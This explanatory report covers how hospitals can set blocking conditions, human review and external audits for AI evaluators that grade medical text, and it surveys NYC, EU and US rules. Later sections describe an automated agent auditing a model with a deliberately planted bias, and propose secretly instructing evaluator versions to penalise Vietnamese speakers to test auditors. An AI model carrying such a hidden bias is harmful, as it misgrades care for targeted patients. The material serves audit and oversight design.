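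Examiners' experience is mixed on how much a must-pass rule reduces reliability. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable. But in *Setting defensible minimum-stations-passed standards in OSCE-type assessments*, Homer (2023) studied 442 sittings of the UK licensing examination and found that the number of stations passed was almost as reliable as the total score (0.73 compared with 0.76). About a quarter of the candidates who failed did so only because they passed too few stations. The loss of reliability was small because the rule counted results from many stations, so a blocking condition for an evaluator should also rest on many cases.

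Hospitals can also limit the burden by keeping the list of blocking conditions short. A result should block deployment if it reveals an error that could seriously harm a patient and that no later step would catch. Missed severe errors and large gaps in accuracy between patient groups clearly qualify. A slight preference for longer letters might not, although MedJUDGE would block deployment for it at every tier. A hospital could instead report and investigate such a preference.

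### Objections to blocking

If every group must pass before anyone can use the evaluator, small groups could block deployment at any hospital with a diverse population, since collecting enough cases from them may take many years. But dropping small groups from the conditions would leave those patients with an evaluator that hasn't been tested on them.

Restricted use avoids both outcomes. The hospital can let the evaluator approve letters for English and Spanish speakers and have clinicians read every letter for Vietnamese speakers. This adds little work when the group is small, but the hospital has to provide enough staff, or Vietnamese speakers will wait longer for their letters. The hospital can still run a severity test for such groups by planting errors.

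Human review protects patients only if it covers the right letters.

| Use of the evaluator | Letters that clinicians read | When the evaluator misses an error |
|---|---|---|
| Approves letters alone | None | The faulty letter goes out |
| Sends rejected letters to clinicians | Rejected letters only | The faulty letter goes out |
| Advises clinicians | All letters | A clinician may still catch the error |

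Checking only the rejected letters reduces false alarms but not missed errors. MedJUDGE suggests human verification of flagged cases as one remedy for a Tier B system with too many errors, and that remedy has this weakness. Even when clinicians read every letter, they may trust the evaluator's approval and read less carefully. MedJUDGE calls for a formal review if clinicians override the evaluator in more than 15 percent of cases. A very low override rate can also be a warning, since it may mean nobody is really checking. The hospital can test this by occasionally planting an error in a letter and intercepting the letter before it reaches the patient.

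Developers can also game thresholds. A developer could adjust the prompt until the evaluator passes on the test letters, repeat the test until the evaluator passes by chance, or call a Tier C product Tier B by promising human checks that never happen. Choosing the measures after seeing the results is just as effective, because one of many is likely to look good by chance. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), therefore tells companies to specify all their main measures and analyses in advance.

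Hospitals can follow the same principle. Developers should know the limits but not see the test letters, and each new attempt should use new letters. The hospital should record every attempt, including failed ones. These steps make the test harder to game, but an evaluator could still detect the kinds of error in the test well and others poorly. Clinicians should therefore keep adding types of error they find in practice.

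The hardest objection to blocking deployment is that delay can also harm patients. In the earlier example, 200 of the hospital's 20,000 letters a year contain a severe error. Suppose an evaluator misses 10 percent of these errors, twice the limit, and clinicians correct every faulty letter it rejects. Whether deploying it would help or harm patients depends on what the hospital does now.

| Current practice | Dangerous letters sent now | Dangerous letters sent if the evaluator takes over |
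|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the letters | 200 | 20 |
| Clinicians read every letter and catch 95% of severe errors | 10 | 20 |

Blocking the evaluator protects patients in the second hospital but exposes patients in the first to 180 more dangerous letters a year. A blocking condition should therefore apply to a particular use of the evaluator, not to every use. In the second hospital, the condition should stop the evaluator from replacing the clinicians. The first hospital could use the same evaluator as an extra check while it looks for a better one. If the evaluator also rejects 5 percent of sound letters, clinicians there would have to read about 1,170 of the 20,000 letters a year, and 180 of those they read would contain a severe error.

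An evaluator used as an extra check can still be unfair. If it catches 95 percent of severe errors for English speakers and 60 percent for Vietnamese speakers, both groups are safer, but a gap has opened between them. Withholding the evaluator from everyone would remove the gap by making both groups less safe. It would be better to use it for both and have clinicians also read the Vietnamese letters. The hospital should set a date for reviewing any such exception, because a temporary exception can easily become permanent if nobody reviews it.

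## What an external audit adds

A developer wants to sell its evaluator, and the hospital buying it wants to save its clinicians time, so both have reasons to read an unclear result favorably. An external auditor should have no such reason. But people use "external audit" for three kinds of work, which uncover different faults.

| Work | Faults it can find | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the test method | No repeat-run baseline, too few cases, no limits set in advance | Wrong counts, selected runs, poor accuracy in practice |
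| Rerunning the tests | Wrong counts, selected runs, a different model version from the one described | Flawed test cases, biased clinician labels |
| Testing on data the developer has never seen | An evaluator tuned to the test cases, poor accuracy for other patients | Errors that the new cases don't contain, biases in the new labels |

MedJUDGE requires an outside audit only in Tier C, and only of the "bias testing methodology". An auditor could therefore approve a sound test plan without checking whether anyone followed it. The developer could organize the other checks that Li, Akhtar and colleagues want in that tier, such as replication at other sites.

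The triage study by Aljohani and colleagues shows why a rerun cannot replace a review of the method. The study compared labeled cases with unlabeled ones, which mixes the effect of the label with the effect of adding a line of text. A reviewer could see this from the study's design, but a rerun would not reveal it. The researchers turned off random sampling, so the same changes in the ratings should reappear.

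To interpret a rerun, the auditor needs to know how much the results should vary. Suppose a developer submits verdicts on 500 discharge letters, and the evaluator's repeat-run baseline is 5 percent. About 25 verdicts should change in a rerun, and rarely more than 35. If 80 change, the developer may have used a different model version, prompt or setting, or chosen which of several runs to submit. Such problems are harder to find when the evaluator is noisy. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured baselines from 2.5 to 23.7 percent in clinical agents built on six models. At 23.7 percent, nearly 120 of the 500 verdicts would change even with an identical setup.

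Only new data can show that a developer has tuned the evaluator to the test cases. Suppose the evaluator misses 2 of 100 severe errors in the developer's letters and 15 of 100 in the auditor's new letters. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference (p is about 0.002), but the new letters may be harder, so clinicians should rate the difficulty of both sets without knowing which is which. If the evaluator runs on the developer's servers, the developer could store the new letters and use them to improve its score in the next audit. The hospital can avoid this by running the evaluator on its own computers or by forbidding the developer to keep the letters.

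### What the auditor needs

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and dates of use | A provider can update a model without telling its users |
| Full prompts and grading criteria | Small changes in wording can change verdicts |
| Every raw grade from every run | Averages can hide missed errors and unstable verdicts |
| Each clinician's original labels | The final labels don't show where clinicians disagreed |
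| Definitions of the patient groups and the source of the data | Records may contain the wrong race or language |
| Failed runs and abandoned tests | The developer may have reported only its best attempt |
| The right to publish | The developer could otherwise suppress a bad result |

Published studies often omit items on this list. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that 40 percent of the studies they reviewed did not report their prompt templates. They recommend recording the model version, access dates, temperature and random seed. Young and Matthews tested some models with reasoning on and off, and one at two levels of numerical precision, so auditors should record those settings too. Even a complete record may not be enough for a commercial model, because its provider can add instructions that neither the hospital nor the auditor can read.

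The right to publish should cover what happens after the audit. *Beyond ideals*, a paper on fairness and transparency in medical AI, says that audit frameworks call for reports on the data, the test results, plans to reduce risks, the final decisions and any later changes to the system. Later changes matter because a hospital might rely on a favorable report about a version it no longer uses. The developer can have a few weeks to correct factual errors and ask for the removal of confidential patient information, but should not be able to veto the findings.

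The Stanford audit by Lu and colleagues illustrates the problem of access. It took 115 person-hours over 8 to 10 months and compared a model developed at Stanford with one from Epic, which makes the hospital's record software. Among cancer inpatients, the Stanford model flagged 89 percent of the patients doctors considered likely to die within a year, while Epic's flagged 27 percent. Much of the gap probably came from the chosen thresholds, since the Stanford model flagged 75 percent of all the cancer inpatients and Epic's only 21 percent.

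Two other features of the audit may have favored the Stanford model. The auditors could not retrieve Epic's past daily predictions, so for these patients they used scores from a single day in June 2021. The doctors labeled the patients between August 2021 and March 2022, when those scores were two to nine months old. For the Stanford model, the auditors used the latest score available when the doctor gave the label. The doctors could also see the Stanford model's flag in a patient's record, but not Epic's prediction, so the flag may have influenced their labels. Lu and colleagues published these details, so others can judge the comparison, which they could not do from the two percentages alone.

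### Conflicts of interest

An auditor who hopes for another contract from the developer has a reason to be lenient. Direct evidence on how much this matters is limited. In a review of radiology products, Walston and colleagues found that manufacturers had sponsored 78 of the 458 studies that described their funding. Sponsored and unsponsored studies had almost the same odds of reporting subgroup results (odds ratio 1.01), but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.49 to 1.92, so sponsorship could have halved the odds or nearly doubled them. The review did not measure whether the subgroup results were more favorable in sponsored studies.

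Having the hospital pay instead does not fully solve the problem, because the hospital may also want the evaluator to pass. A group of hospitals could choose the auditor and pay a fixed fee in advance. The auditor should not sell the developer fixes for the faults it finds, and it should disclose in its report who paid for the audit, who chose the auditor and whether it has other business with the developer.

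The auditor's own software can create another conflict. If the evaluator is a GPT model and the auditor uses another GPT model to write test cases or check verdicts, both may miss the same errors. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an automated audit in which an AI agent looks for a bias that researchers planted in a medical model. The agent starts with ten observations: three in which the bias appears, two with the patient's demographic details swapped, and five controls. It then investigates until it gives a verdict or its budget runs out. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, scores the agent's conclusion against a description of the actual bias.

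The researchers also wanted an open-source agent for this work, and looked for the one whose scores were closest to GPT-5's. This is a questionable way to choose an auditor, because an agent that found a bias GPT-5 had missed would score differently and could rank below one that missed it too. Since the researchers knew which biases they had planted, they could have chosen the agent that found them most reliably.

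Hospitals could use planted biases to test human auditors as well. For example, a hospital could prepare six versions of an evaluator and secretly instruct three of them to deduct points from answers for Vietnamese speakers. If an auditor declares those three fair, the hospital has little reason to trust that auditor's approval of a real product. The unbiased versions are necessary because an auditor could otherwise pass by calling every version biased.

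### Adapting published audit procedures

Most published procedures test models that answer medical questions. *Framework for bias evaluation in large language models in healthcare settings* (Templin et al., 2025) proposes five steps. The auditors first agree with the people affected on the audit's purpose and the acceptable risk. They then adapt the test to the local patient population, run it on realistic clinical scenarios, weigh the results against what would be lost by not using the model, and keep monitoring the model after deployment.

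An audit of an evaluator can keep this order, but its scenarios have to include both patients and good and bad answers labeled by clinicians. Auditors also have to weigh the costs differently, because the alternative to an evaluator may be a clinician reading every answer or nobody reading any.

*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* describes three tasks for human raters. They look for bias in a single answer, compare two answers to the same question, or compare the answers to two questions that differ only in the patient's identity or other context. To use the last task as an identity-swap test of an evaluator, auditors must pair both questions with the same answer. For the other two tasks, raters can assess the evaluator's verdicts and explanations.

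The toolbox also lists six kinds of bias, including failure to challenge a biased premise, which is especially useful for testing evaluators. Suppose a man asks how much less pain relief his father needs because he is Black. A chatbot that suggests a smaller dose has accepted the false premise. Auditors can check whether the evaluator rejects that answer for the right reason.

Red teaming means looking for ways to make a system fail. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes a study in which each team had at least one physician and one computer scientist or engineer. The teams wrote prompts that a clinician might realistically use and avoided artificial tricks. A team testing an evaluator would write plausible but unsafe answers and record which ones the evaluator accepts. Red teaming is good for finding new types of error, but it does not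 give an error rate, because the teams look for failures instead of sampling ordinary cases.

*Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, a study of AI-written nursing care, combines a statistical analysis of themes in the text with experts' ratings of its clinical quality. Auditors could analyze an evaluator's explanations in the same way, for instance by counting how often "noncompliance" appears for each patient group. But clinicians still have to check the verdicts, because explanations can omit what influenced a grade, as the label experiments described earlier showed.

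MedJUDGE includes a procedure written specifically for evaluators, though it covers only how errors accumulate when several work together. For Tiers B and C, Li, Akhtar and colleagues require five steps:

1. Measure each evaluator's error rate on cases that experts have labeled.
2. Estimate how often the evaluators make errors on the same cases.
3. Calculate the error rate of the whole system and compare it with the limit for the tier.
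4. Identify cases in which all the evaluators could fail together, such as rare diseases or underrepresented groups.
5. Document why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The developer can carry out all five steps alone. An outside reviewer would be valuable at the third step, because the published formula for correlated errors has the problems described earlier. The reviewer should also question the last step, since a developer is poorly placed to decide which risks to patients are acceptable.

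### New York City's experience with hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor cannot have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the audited company may pay for the audit.

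The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and continue to use the tool.

The city's rules allow the auditor to leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The summary must still give the reason, the number of applicants in the group and their selection rate. Publishing the counts is a good rule for small patient groups too, but a percentage is a poor cutoff. An auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 among 100,000 applicants, which is large enough to analyze, but would have to include a group of seven among 300, whose impact ratio would mean very little. An audit of an evaluator should instead consider the number of relevant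 cases in the group, such as unacceptable answers.

The impact ratio would also be the wrong measure for an evaluator. In the earlier example of groups A and B, the evaluator accepted about 79 percent of answers for each group, which gives a ratio of 0.997. A New York audit would find the groups almost equal, even though the evaluator was far worse at rejecting unacceptable answers for group B. The law does not require auditors to check whether a hiring tool's decisions are correct, but an audit of a medical evaluator has to check whether its decisions are correct.

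Compliance with the law appears to have been low. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that play a large enough part in hiring decisions and lets each employer decide whether its own tool qualifies. An outsider usually cannot tell whether an employer has no such tool or is ignoring the law.

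Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. If a similar rule for medical evaluators let each hospital decide whether its evaluator "affects patients", many hospitals would have a reason to say no. A public register of all evaluators in use, including those hospitals consider exempt, would let outsiders question that decision.

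### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, but these do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. The amendments have been in force since July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

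| High-risk systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including emergency patient triage | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

By October 2026, only one of the supporting standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers how companies manage quality. A developer therefore cannot yet show compliance by following an official European standard for bias tests.

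Li, Akhtar and colleagues are too broad when they write that the Act classifies medical AI and language models as high-risk. *Chapter III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant articles, sets out two conditions for the product route. The AI system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need assessment by an outside body. An evaluator that only ranks models for a research benchmark would not meet these conditions. An evaluator that approves the decisions of an emergency triage chatbot would probably be high-risk under Annex III.

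An evaluator of discharge letters is harder to classify. It might count as a medical device itself, or as a safety component if the letter-writing system is a device. Under the 2026 amendments, a safety component is a system whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The provider determines that purpose, and systems intended only for efficiency, convenience or the non-safety aspects of quality control do not qualify. A developer could therefore market its evaluator as a tool for style and efficiency while hospitals use it to catch overdoses. An auditor should compare the stated purpose with how clinicians use the evaluator.

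A notified body, an organization authorized by a government, carries out any outside assessment that a high-risk product needs. The European Commission's *Annex 7*, part of the Act's text, gives the notified body full access to the training and test data where necessary for its work. The notified body can also require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. These powers go well beyond the review of methods in MedJUDGE and could include tests on new data. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from an association of notified bodies, notes that these bodies may need independent datasets for such tests.

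European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health, which auditors need to compare patient groups. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The amendments have extended this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. A hospital may therefore be able to test its evaluator for ethnic bias even if the evaluator is not high-risk, provided the data are strictly necessary.

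The rules for medical devices may change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the device laws and move them to a part of the AI Act's product list where most high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The 2026 amendments are narrower and allow the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gives the same protection.

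### Rules and voluntary schemes in the United States

The United States has no single equivalent of the AI Act. Several rules could apply to an evaluator, depending on who supplies it and how a hospital uses it.

| Rule or scheme | Main requirement | Does it cover an evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| Nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (2024) | Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar data, and to reduce the risk of discrimination | Probably, if the grades support decisions about care |
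| Certification rule for health software, HTI-1 (2024) | Developers of certified record software must disclose how they tested the predictive tools they supply, including for fairness | Possibly, if it comes with the record software |
| FDA rules for medical devices | Makers of higher-risk devices must show that they are safe and effective | Only if its intended use makes it a device |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance (2025) | Voluntary: hospitals assess AI tools for risk and bias and monitor them | Yes, but it has no specific tests for evaluators |
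| URAC accreditation (2025) | Voluntary: an outside organization reviews how developers or health-care providers manage AI | Yes, as part of the organization's AI use |

The duties in the nondiscrimination rule began in May 2025. They apply to tools that support clinical decisions, so they do not cover an evaluator used only for a public benchmark. The rule's "reasonable efforts" standard leaves much to the hospital's judgment, and the rule does not require an independent audit or a minimum number of patients from each group.

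HTI-1 covers predictive tools whose output supports decisions, and it lists "evaluation" as a type of output. It could therefore cover an evaluator that checks notes inside a hospital's record system. It would not cover one that the hospital built itself, because its disclosure requirements apply to developers of certified software. In December 2025, the responsible agency proposed removing these requirements.

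The FDA decides whether software is a medical device based on its intended use. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, but only if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An evaluator that releases discharge letters without a clinician reading them could not rely on this exemption, though it might still fall outside the device rules if its purpose is purely administrative. Li, Akhtar and colleagues expect some Tier C evaluators to count as devices, but none of the 49 studies they reviewed discussed how the FDA would classify an evaluator. The FDA's guidance on planned changes to AI devices is not legally binding, and submitting a plan for such changes is optional, although Li, Akhtar and colleagues describe the guidance as making ongoing evaluation mandatory.

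Official approval does not prove fairness either. Walston and colleagues point out that FDA approval or a European CE mark means a product performs appropriately for its intended use, not that it is unbiased for particular groups. Regulators also do not require companies to publish the supporting evidence in peer-reviewed journals. Accreditation is even more indirect evidence of fairness, because it mainly examines how an organization manages its AI tools. A hospital could have an excellent committee and written policies and still use an evaluator that misses a quarter of severe errors in letters for Vietnamese speakers.

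None of these US rules or schemes generally requires an outsider to rerun an evaluator's bias tests or to test the evaluator on new data. A hospital that wants either should write it into the purchase contract, together with access to the items listed earlier and the right to publish. The hospital has the most leverage before it signs, because a developer has little reason to open its records to an auditor after the sale.
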